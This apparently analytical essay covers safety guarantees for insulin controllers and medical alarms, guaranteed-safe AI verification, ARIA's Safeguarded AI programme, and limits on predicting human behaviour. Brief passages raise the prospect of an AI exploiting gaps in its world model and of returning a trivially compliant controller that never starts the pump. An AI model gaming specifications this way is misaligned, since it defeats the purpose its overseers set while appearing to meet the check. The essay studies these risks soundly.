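A split specification limits how low glucose can go, unlike a population guarantee alone, but in the single-dose example it gains little over the worst-case guarantee. The absolute limit allows $146/200 = 0.73$ units and the probabilistic limit allows 1.35 units, so the absolute limit sets the maximum dose. A split specification is more useful when the controller can still act while glucose is between the two limits, such as by stopping insulin as glucose falls.

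*Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* presents a design that resembles a split specification, but it proves neither part. A predictive controller proposes a dose every five minutes, and a safety layer reduces the dose if there is already too much insulin on board, which is insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not yet taken effect. To set a limit, the layer calculates how much insulin would be on board under standard treatment if insulin were absorbed and used up at any speed within 30% of the usual value. This gives a lower and an upper curve, and the layer adds a third halfway between them.

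The layer then chooses among these curves based on how glucose is changing and how far the patient seems to be departing from the model. It uses the lowest curve when the patient seems increasingly prone to low glucose, and a higher one when the opposite seems true. It removes the limit if glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL and rising at an increasing rate, and the departure from the model is also growing towards high glucose.

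The researchers simulated 10 virtual adults 10 times each, over 36 hours with sensor noise and four announced meals. Insulin sensitivity and two other parameters rose and fell by 30% over the day, timed so that all three pushed glucose in the same direction.

| Share of time | No limit | Fixed middle curve | Switching limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 54 mg/dL | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 13.7% | 5.8% | 0% |
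| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 83.8% | 61.9% | 92.7% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 2.4% | 32.5% | 6.3% |

An inflexible rule can leave glucose too high. Under the fixed limit, it was above 180 mg/dL about a third of the time. The switching limit did much better, but its 0% of time below 70 mg/dL must be a median, since the paper lists a nonzero spread beside it. The count of low episodes implies that at least a quarter of the runs had one. Testing ten virtual adults also provides little evidence about rare patients. Even if none of the ten ever fell below 54 mg/dL, the share of such adults who would could be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence bound).

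The simulation also did not test the uncertainty that the layer was designed to handle. The layer's 30% interval covers how fast insulin is absorbed and used up, but each virtual adult kept their usual insulin speed while other parameters varied during the day. The good results therefore show that switching between three limits works well when sensitivity drifts, but not that the interval protects a patient whose insulin lasts longer than expected.

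A true absolute limit would be much stricter. With sensitivities up to 200 and no help from food, insulin on board beyond the patient's background supply could not exceed $(G-54)/200$ units. At a glucose of 140 that is 0.43 units, while Kovatchev and colleagues gave their simulated patients 5 units for a single meal. A controller that kept to this limit could not cover a meal unless it could rely on the patient to eat it. That helps explain why the layer drops its limit when glucose is rising, and also why it cannot guarantee anything then. Runtime shields that rely on forecasts involve the same tradeoff between blocking useful doses and permitting dangerous ones. The limit is this strict mostly because it allows for a sensitivity of 200, which few patients come near.

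### A worst case for one patient

Suppose a patient's records show that their sensitivity is within 30% of 50, or between 35 and 65. The largest dose that is safe across that range is $130/65 = 2$ units, more than the 1.35 units that the population guarantee allows. For a patient whose sensitivity is within 30% of 120, the largest safe dose is 0.83 units. If such ranges contain the true sensitivity for 95% of patients, at most 5% of patients fall below 70 mg/dL, the same failure probability as before. But the patient with a sensitivity of 50 now ends at 100 mg/dL instead of 133, and most of the very sensitive patients are protected too.

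Kushner, Bortz and colleagues, in *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis*, apply this idea to a whole control loop. They had records from 50 people with type 1 diabetes, with 40 nights each of glucose readings and insulin doses. Instead of fitting a physiological model with dozens of parameters, they fitted simple equations that predict a range of glucose values. One equation for the first patient is

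$$G(t+60) \in 0.58\,G(t-60) + 0.62\,G(t) - 16.08\,I(t-60) + [-28.2,\ 27.8],$$

where times are in minutes and $I$ is insulin on board. If glucose has been steady at 120 mg/dL with 1 unit on board, the equation predicts between 100 and 156 an hour from now. A second equation, which looks two hours ahead, gives 102 to 140 under the same conditions. The method requires every equation to hold at once, so here the range narrows to 102 to 140.

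To check a controller, they combined these ranges with the controller's equations and used a solver to find the highest and lowest glucose that any permitted course could reach over five hours. The search covered every starting history with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and between 0.5 and 4 units of insulin on board. This analysis is worst-case, but the set it covers comes from one person's data. *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* narrows a different part of the modelled set. It learns ranges for meals and exercise from past behaviour but gives the patient's physiology fixed values. Discarding contradicted models during anaesthesia also narrows the set, but the initial models come from other people.

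Kushner and colleagues tested a published PID controller related to a commercial insulin pump. Its usual tuning rule divides a person's daily insulin by 135 to get the main gain. Under that rule, they could rule out high glucose for 38 of 44 patients but low glucose for only 2. They then searched for a better gain for each patient and fitted a new rule to the results, using daily insulin and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months. The share of patients whose predicted glucose stayed within bounds rose from 5% to 82%.

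That predicted improvement is large but less certain than it looks. Kushner and colleagues fitted the new rule to most of the same patients, holding back only five. They also note that real pumps have extra safety features, such as stopping insulin when low glucose is likely, so the original tuning is probably safer in practice than their analysis suggests.

A bigger concern is that, for patients whose original gain looked unsafe, the search tried only that gain and higher ones. A higher gain can reduce low glucose at night, because the controller cuts insulin more sharply as glucose falls, but it also means a larger dose after a meal. The data contained no meals, so the analysis could not detect this danger. The new rule's gain also drops abruptly just above an HbA1c of 7%. For someone who uses 25 units a day, the formula gives a gain of 0.68 at 7.0% and 0.31 at 7.1%, a difference that physiology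 would not explain.

The analysis is exhaustive only for courses that obey the fitted equations. When Kushner and colleagues tested the ranges on held-out data, about 95% of readings fell inside, with individual patients in their sample between 89% and 99%. If misses were independent, only about 5% of five-hour stretches would stay inside the ranges at all 60 five-minute steps. Real misses cluster, so the true figure is higher, but it is still well below 95%. A more serious problem is that the researchers left out every night on which a patient needed sugar to treat low glucose, because the amounts of sugar were not recorded. Those nights matter most for a safety analysis, and Kushner and colleagues acknowledge the bias.

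### An alarm that ignores the patient's parameters

Personal models need weeks of data, which an anaesthetist does not have for a new patient. *Parameter-Invariant Monitor Design for Cyber Physical Systems* (Weimer, Ivanov and colleagues, 2018) describes monitors that do not estimate the patient's parameters. They raise an alarm when an event such as a meal or a breathing problem occurs, and are designed to have the same false alarm rate in every patient.

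Three glucose readings taken at equal intervals are enough to show the idea. Suppose each patient's glucose normally follows a straight line, with a level and slope that differ between patients. The combination

$$y_1 - 2y_2 + y_3$$

is zero for every straight line. Readings of 150, 140 and 130 give zero, and so do 110, 115 and 120. A meal bends the line, and 150, 140 and 145 give 15. Sensor noise makes the result vary, but by the same amount for every patient, so a single alarm threshold produces a single false-alarm rate. The designer never has to find out anyone's level or slope.

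In general, the readings $y$ are the sum of known patterns $F$ in unknown amounts $\mu$, a possible event pattern $g$ of size $a$, and noise $n$ of unknown strength $\sigma$:

$$y = F\mu + a\,g + \sigma n .$$

If the columns of $F$ are orthonormal, multiplying by $I-FF^{\top}$ removes everything that $\mu$ could have contributed. Dividing the result by its length removes the unknown noise strength. The monitor then tests whether the remaining direction fits the event and, separately, whether it fits normal operation. If the readings fit both or neither, it gives a warning instead of a verdict.

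The false-alarm rate combines the two guarantees because it is a probability that holds for every value of the parameters. The exact result requires a model of the right form and independent, normally distributed noise. It does not strictly apply to the meal detector, because the patterns in $F$ include the patient's past glucose readings, which are themselves noisy.

Weimer and colleagues compared their meal detector with three others on clinical data, tuning each to about two false alarms a day. Their detector found 86.9% of meals, and the others found between 73.4% and 79.4%. For every patient, it found at least 55% of meals and produced no more than 3.7 false alarms a day. Its performance varied less between patients than that of the other detectors, but the patient with the most false alarms still had nearly twice the average number.

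A second monitor, used during lung surgery on infants, watches for pulmonary shunts, which can occur when the breathing tube slips and only one lung receives air. It uses the carbon dioxide in exhaled breath and the volume of air to warn before the pulse oximeter shows a fall in oxygen. At one false alarm an hour, it predicted 88% of critical shunts about 90 seconds early. A standard detector that first estimated each infant's parameters caught 18%. The authors explain that the physiological model captures trends but predicts poorly, and that noisy, incomplete readings make its parameters hard to estimate. *Parameter-Invariant Design of Medical Alarms* (Weimer, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) had earlier reported about 80% detection in 26 infants, at about two false alarms an hour in 172 operations without a shunt. With only 26 infants, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 61%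 to 93%.

An experiment on a building comes closest to a direct test of invariance, because the researchers could change the unknown parameter, which was whether a window was open. The invariant monitor had to detect a stuck air vent without that information. It missed 10.1% of faults with the window open and 9.8% with it closed, while a monitor designed for an open window missed 10.0% and 18.2% respectively. But the invariant monitor's false-alarm rate changed from 5.1% to 0.2%, so only its miss rate stayed roughly constant.

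Invariance prevents the monitor from detecting any event that looks like a change in the parameters. In the three-reading example, exercise that lowers glucose at a steady rate looks like a patient with a steeper slope, and the combination stays at zero. False alarms also matter more once a machine acts on them. A person who eats three meals a day would get about 2.6 correct alarms and 2 false ones each day. That is tolerable if the alarms only prompt the user, but a pump that gave a full meal dose after every alarm would give insulin for two uneaten meals a day.

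### What each combination depends on

| Method | What the designer must know | What it protects against | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity set | A set of distributions that contains the true one | Errors in the fitted distribution and limited shifts | A larger shift, or a kind of patient that no distribution in the set includes |
| Split specification | Ranges for the severe limit and a distribution for the ordinary one | Severe harm in every modelled patient | Patients outside the ranges, or a controller that may release the limit |
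| Patient-specific model | Enough records from the patient, in the conditions of use | Differences between people | Meals, illness or other changes that the records do not contain |
| Parameter-invariant monitor | The form of the equations, the event's pattern and the type of noise | Wrong estimates of the patient's parameters | Events that resemble a parameter change, or equations of the wrong form |

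The first two methods decide how cautious to be with patients the controller cannot tell apart, so a larger dose for the typical patient always means more risk for the sensitive one. A patient-specific model adds information about the patient, so it can improve treatment for both, as the doses of 2 and 0.83 units did. However, it also goes out of date fastest. If illness or exercise doubled the first patient's sensitivity from 50 to 100, the 2-unit dose would lower their glucose from 200 mg/dL to zero in the straight-line example, while the worst-case dose of 0.65 units would lower it to 135. A designer who uses personal ranges therefore needs a cautious dose to return to and a monitor that detects, before the next large dose, that the patient has moved outside those ranges.

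## Which kind of guarantee does guaranteed-safe AI ask for?

Guaranteed-safe AI accepts a worst-case proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or a mixture of the two. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues introduced the term in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) for a family of existing research proposals. They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in very capable AI systems, and that developers should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices.

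### Three parts and their counterparts in a device

The framework has three parts. The world model is a formal description of how the world responds to the AI's actions. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. A verified insulin loop already has all three:

| Part | In a verified insulin loop | In guaranteed-safe AI |
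|---|---|---|
| AI system | The controller that sets the pump | Anything from a code translator to a household robot |
| World model | Equations for glucose and insulin, with ranges for patients, meals and sensor errors | Everything the AI could affect that matters for safety |
| Safety specification | Glucose stays between 70 and 300 mg/dL | For the household robot, "no harm comes to humans" |
| Verifier | A program such as dReach, ProbReach or a flowpipe tool | A theorem prover, or a program that bounds a probability |

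The framework requires more of the world model than device researchers usually provide. The model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little. The 12-hour insulin proof does not meet this standard because it left out the error in its fitted digestion curve. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments. Its world model is "a model of the human body" plus the environmental factors that contribute to disease. The insulin simulator, by comparison, has 13 states, covers one disease, and needed a revision to add a missing hormone.

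The specification is also harder to write. A glucose limit is a pair of numbers, but "harm" needs a definition. As a starting point, the guaranteed-safe AI proposal offers a causal definition, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a stated default and a different action would have led to a better one. If the exercising patient's glucose falls from 100 to 60 mg/dL without any insulin, this counts as a failure under a glucose limit, but an insulin-only pump did no harm under the causal definition because no other dose would have helped. The causal definition is fairer to the device, but a verifier can apply it only if the world model also predicts what would have happened under every other dose.

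### Where a probability is enough

A system can be defined as guaranteed safe if there is a proof that it meets its specification for all inputs, or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning that the true probability is never higher than the bound. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation, so the framework does not require zero risk.

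The definition even allows an estimate that becomes correct only as computing time grows without limit, which would be little help to a patient who needs a dose tonight. Dalrymple and colleagues are stricter when they discuss verifiers, which they rank from level 0 to level 10. They say that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked after a finite time. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and a worst-case proof is the special case in which that bound is zero. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof.

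On this scale, flowpipes and ProbReach's rigorous mode reach level 9. Sampling virtual patients is harder to place. It gives a definite bound after a finite number of runs, but at 95% confidence that bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so it isn't sound in the sense that level 9 requires.

They are wary of evidence from testing for a different reason, which is that conditions can change after the test. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the formula for clean runs, that conclusion has 63% confidence, and at 95% confidence the upper bound is three failures per million miles. But the figure stops being valid if, for example, other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. They advise developers to assume that distribution shift will occur, because powerful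 AI will itself create new situations.

### When the world model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where each possibility has a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify such probabilities and the model only lists what might happen. They suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check every one. A single system can use both kinds, with precise models of its hardware and looser ones of the people around it.

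They also show how to allow for errors in the model itself. If the model has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far, a proof that covers $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

An insulin controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 1,000, a flawless proof holds for a whole day with a probability of only 75%. For 95% over a year, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about one in two million. The formula turns a worst-case proof into a bound on probability, but the proof does not include $\varepsilon$, so someone has to estimate it from observations. Estimating such a small number would take millions of steps.

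### A bound from the most worrying plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a verifier that checks each action just before the AI takes it. The verifier considers several theories about the world, one of which is assumed to be right, though nobody knows which. If it uses the highest risk that any of them predicts, the true risk cannot be higher. So that the AI can still act, the verifier ignores theories that the data have made implausible.

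In the mathematical version, each theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as observations arrive. The verifier ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its prior weight and $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

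$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid \tau^*) \ \le\ \max_{\tau\ \text{kept}}\ \Pr(\text{harm}\mid \tau)$$

for every action at every time. The method takes the worst case over theories, while each theory gives a probability.

Suppose three theories about a patient started with equal weight, and the readings so far have changed the weights as follows:

| Theory | Weight after the readings | Predicted risk of low glucose from a dose |
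|---|---|---|
| Typical patient | 90% | 1% |
| Sensitive patient | 8% | 20% |
| Very sensitive patient | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average risk is 4.3%. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the verifier drops the third theory and reports a risk of 20%, with just under 85% confidence. With $\alpha$ at 1%, it keeps all three and reports a risk of 90%, with just under 97% confidence. Model falsification in the propofol simulations worked similarly, but used a fixed tolerance for error instead of $\alpha$.

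More theories require a smaller $\alpha$ for the same confidence, which makes the verifier reject more actions. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on an artificial task with 1,024 equally weighted theories, where 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below about one in 20,000. The AI chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and the episode ended in an "explosion" if the reward was too high. With $\alpha$ near zero, the verifier rejected almost every action, which left few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a verifier that uses the average risk, and sometimes worse. Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't ensure that the whole episode is safe. If every action carried a 10% risk, 25 of them would end in an explosion 93% of the time.

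The theorem holds only if the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero. For a patient, the true theory would have to get every probability right, including those for meals, exercise and sensor faults, and no simulator in this field comes close to doing that. Another version, for independent observations from a fixed distribution, has no $\alpha$ to choose, but it guarantees the bound only after an unspecified amount of data.

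The data must also record harm correctly. As long as harm is recorded correctly, no observation can distinguish the theory that predicts harm from one that predicts recorded harm. If a pulse oximeter reads too high for some patients, the record is wrong from the start, because their low oxygen never enters the data. Bengio and colleagues leave building a reliable source of information about harm to future work.

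### Hypotheses that leave some things open

The formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows imprecise-probability models, which give a set of distributions where an ordinary model gives one. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the world model may return a set $m(s,a)$ of distributions over what happens next, and the verifier then has to bound the harm for every choice from these sets. Ambiguity sets apply the same idea to a patient population, but in the world model the true distribution can change at every step.

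Suppose a device sounds an alarm to wake its user when glucose is low, and the model's only assumption is that each alarm has an 80% to 95% chance of waking them, whatever has happened before. The chance that two alarms in a row fail is then at most $0.2\times0.2 = 4\%$. The designer doesn't have to know how the chance varies within the 80% to 95% range. But the 4% bound doesn't hold if someone who sleeps through the first alarm has a 50% chance of sleeping through the second, because the chance that both fail can then reach 10%.

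Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, makes such sets learnable. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the AI chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result. The true distribution only has to belong to at least one set with positive prior weight. A hypothesis could therefore describe how fast insulin acts without specifying when the patient eats. Bengio and colleagues list such partial theories as an open problem for their method.

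This assumption is weaker and, when applied to people, more believable. But if a hypothesis leaves meals unspecified, the AI has to plan for the worst meals, so the designer avoids a false assumption by accepting more conservative plans.

### The dispute over proofs about models

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. The engineers who landed the Perseverance rover on Mars used a verification tool to check that its software was free of certain errors. But by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions, and the tool did not address the rest. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

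Two further objections concern biology. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole body for years, whereas in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The simulation would also need a starting state, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also says that biology is far too poorly understood for such proofs.

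Insulin research suggests that this demand for detail is too strong. De Pereda and colleagues bounded a patient's glucose for five hours with a few equations and no simulated cells. But insulin research also supports Dickson's main point. One controller had a proven glucose limit for a three-state model, but glucose exceeded that limit in all six patients of a 13-state simulator, which itself only approximates a body.

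Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 framework, replied to Dickson in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that engineers design bridges with models whose limits they know, and that the results last far longer than "short periods". A proof also does not have to simulate everything. For example, conservation of energy sets a permanent limit on how far a mass on a spring can swing, and finding that limit does not require calculating the mass's path. The pen-and-paper insulin proof has this form, since it only shows that glucose must turn back whenever it touches a limit.

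Critics in the same discussion answered that bridge rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand, but that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit what the rules leave out. This problem matters more for AI than for a simple insulin controller, which does not search for gaps in its model. An AI system that looks for high-scoring plans may exploit such gaps even without intending harm.

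Omohundro also narrowed the claim, writing that nobody can prevent all physical failures but engineers can bound their probability. For DNA synthesis, he proposes machines that provably refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an authority, rather than proofs of which sequences are safe. Such a machine is much easier to verify, but people would still have to decide which sequences to sign.

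Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The first argument is convincing, but the second is weaker, because a plan needs to work only in the circumstances that arise, while a proof has to cover every circumstance in the modelled set. Anaesthetists bring most patients safely through surgery without any model that could prove they will do so for every patient.

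Some proponents already ask for less than proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, the speaker argues that highly general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The safety figures for drugs come from trials on samples of patients, so a comparable bound for AI would be a population guarantee. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also accepts systems that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability, and notes that verifiable world models are still hard to build.

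### The Safeguarded AI programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the framework's lead author. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

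ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the abilities the programme had meant to pay a specialist team to develop. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that £18 million moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before.

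According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also cancelled a planned second call for cyber-physical projects, in which software acts on physical processes, and made cybersecurity the focus. Eight projects share £22 million to prove that production software and hardware are secure. Medical-device controllers remain on Ammann's list of possible applications, but none of the eight projects is described as working on them. Cybersecurity suits proof better than medicine does, because engineers can read the code they want to verify but can't directly read the equations that govern a patient's body.

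Even there, ARIA does not treat a proof as conclusive. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) describes a further call, open since September 2026, in which a separate team attacks each verified system to look for weaknesses. For scientific models in fields such as epidemiology and economics, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model does not contradict itself, but it can still be wrong about how people behave.

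### What cheaper proofs would change for devices

Machine proof has advanced quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026) describes the same work in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI formulated its results fully in the proof language Lean.

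For medical devices, this removes most of the obstacles that come from human error and the work of doing the mathematics. A proof checker would have rejected the overly broad theorem about the shared kernel for propofol patients. A prover could also determine whether the six inequalities behind the three-state insulin controller can all hold at once, given numbers for the gains and ranges. Bugs in a flowpipe program would no longer matter much, as long as a small trusted checker accepts the program's output.

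It is less certain that AI would reduce computing time. The surgical benchmark took 30 hours to cover at most one hour of surgery because the solver had to divide the patient ranges into boxes. An AI might instead find a certificate, such as a formula whose value can never cross a certain level while the patient is safe. Certificates can be hard to find but take much less computation to check, and Ammann wants the programme's tools to store and reuse them. But no prover can prove a false claim. With the full ranges, which include a body weight of 0 kg, a good prover might well return a counterexample. That would also be useful, because it would show the designer which patients to remove from the set.

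Better proofs cannot supply missing facts about patients. If researchers have measured only 30 people, a theorem cannot make the distribution fitted to their data more certain. A proof also cannot reveal a hormone missing from the equations, correct an oximeter that reads too high, or show that next year's patients will resemble this year's. If a dose that is safe for the most sensitive patient is too small for the others, a faster prover cannot remove that conflict.

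The specification also matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. For example, the limits in the propofol study required no minimum depth of anaesthesia, so an AI system asked for any controller that provably respects them could return one that never starts the pump.

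## How well can the responses of people and institutions be bounded or fitted?

A world model for an AI system that lends money, gives advice or steers through a crowd has to describe how people respond. That is harder than modeling how the body responds to insulin, and even the insulin researchers' simulator lacked a hormone for its first five years. Those researchers also had several advantages that are mostly unavailable to someone modeling people and institutions.

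### What physiology gives a modeller

Physiology has conserved quantities. Glucose that leaves the blood has to go somewhere, and de Pereda and colleagues tracked the total in blood and tissues to keep their bounds tight. Social life has a few conserved quantities too. A payment leaves one account and arrives in another, and nobody has more than 24 hours in a day. Beliefs and trust aren't conserved. For example, someone who passes on a rumour still has it.

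Physiologists can also repeat an experiment by giving one person the same meal and the same dose on several mornings. But someone who has fallen for a fake email will probably react differently to the next one. With institutions, there may also be too few cases. There are only about 200 national governments, fewer than the 299 clean cases needed to support a bound of 1%, and they often copy one another.

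Physiological parameters usually have a physical meaning, so clinical studies can supply a range for them. Behavioural parameters often don't. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use a common model of how people walk. The probability of a step $u$ depends on $Q(u)$, which measures how well the step serves the person's assumed goal:

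$$P(u) \propto e^{\beta Q(u)} .$$

Fisac and colleagues treat $\beta$, traditionally called the person's rationality, as a measure of how well the model fits, because someone who walks around a coffee spill that is missing from the robot's model will look irrational. No study of walkers could establish the range of $\beta$ in the way that a clinical study can measure the volume that insulin spreads through, because the value of $\beta$ depends on what the modeller left out.

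Finally, people can learn what a rule is, anticipate it and get round it, whereas a patient's tissues do not change in response to an engineer's proof about them. One advantage of studying people is that a researcher can ask them what they intend to do.

### How predictable are individual lives?

The best-known test of predictability is a competition that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues described in 2020 in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave 160 teams the same data on about 4,000 US families, covering each child from birth to age 9, and asked the teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The researchers then scored all the predictions on the same families, whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

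The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average every time. The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and close to 0 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than it would be if the model predicted the average for everyone. The best models were only slightly better than a regression with four variables chosen by an expert. In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik said he was "really, really surprised" by the results.

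*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² values are hard to compare across outcomes because some outcomes are more common than others. In the training data, 6% of families had been evicted, while 23% of parents had been in job training. But the choice of method mattered little for any outcome. Most of the variation in error was between families, and nearly every team found the same children hard to predict.

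Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They divide the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f(X)$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}} .$$

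Irreducible error arises when people with identical data $X$ have different outcomes $Y$. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and an actual one of 1.75. No survey at age 9 could have recorded that he would spend that term attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games, or that his grades would recover once his mother ordered him back upstairs.

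More data improves predictions less than one might hope. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) ran a similar competition in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams used government registers covering the whole population, and others used a detailed survey of 1,382 people.

| Best model | Share of people who had a child that it identified | Share of its predicted births that happened |
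|---|---|---|
| Registers | 64% | 55% |
| Survey | 66% | 91% |

The two rows are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. Chance explains part of the error, since a couple trying to conceive may or may not succeed in a given month. Sivak and colleagues simulated this and other chance events to estimate the best possible F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the two shares. For the survey, the best possible score was between 0.86 and 0.94, and the best model reached 0.76. For the registers, it was between 0.88 and 0.96, and the best model reached 0.59. A fine-tuned language model reached 0.57. Adding people to the register data beyond about 100,000 made little difference. Asking people whether and when they intended to have a child was much more useful. A model with only that information scored 0.64 and did at least as well as 62% of the survey entries.

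Some outcomes are easier to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models can predict these two outcomes from essays about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. But everyone in that study was born in Britain in 1958, so it is unclear how well the result applies to people today.

A population guarantee is possible even when individual outcomes are hard to predict. For example, a forecast that about 6% of families will face eviction doesn't require knowing which ones. But without individual predictions, an AI system has to be more conservative to avoid harm. If its financial advice would harm 6% of families and nobody can tell which ones, it must either withhold the advice from everyone, including the 94% it would not harm, or accept the harm. The guarantee itself fails only if the 6% estimate is wrong or the rate changes.

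### Language models as virtual people

For human behaviour, the nearest equivalent of a virtual patient is a language model that answers questions as a particular person or group would. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of moral choices, economic decisions and opinions. Each model had to predict what share of a group chose each answer. With $P$ for the real shares, $Q$ for the predicted ones and $U$ for equal shares, the score is essentially

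$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right).$$

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its predictions were about 59% as far from the truth as equal shares were. The score uses total variation distance, so it can be used directly in the bound for distribution shift. Suppose people's real answers are a distance of 0.4 from equal shares. The predictions of a model with this score would typically be about 0.24 from the real answers, so a failure probability of 5% among simulated people could be as high as 29% among real ones.

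Newer models have since replaced all those tested, and scores rose steadily with model size, so current models probably do better. But size may not fix everything, since training a model to follow instructions improved its predictions where most people agree and worsened them where people are divided. The divided questions matter more for safety because on them some people in a group respond differently from the majority.

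A digital twin is a language model that imitates one real person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the accuracy of one published set of twins as about 0.72, or 0.88 relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found that this measure makes the twins look more accurate than they are. They invited people from the same dataset back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared their answers with their twins' answers.

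| What the language model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of answers about a person's personality and preferences improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographic facts, a difference that could be due to chance. They improved the correlation more, but at 0.20 it is still weak. The average answer of all the twins differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying roughly ten real people would give a similarly accurate average.

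The twins' answers also varied less than those of real people, a serious fault in a tool for estimating rare harm. Suppose the virtual patients in the single-dose example had a log standard deviation of 0.32, a fifth less than the real patients' 0.4. A dose chosen to take 5% of the virtual patients below 70 mg/dL would take about 9% of the real ones below it.

Virtual patients must also respond correctly to treatments they have not had before. Peng and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, twins from this dataset reproduced only about half of the experimental effects seen in people. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a more structured method that worked for new people and new products, but only within a single pricing task. Answering a survey question is also very different from living with an AI system's decisions for a year.

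### When the policy changes the people

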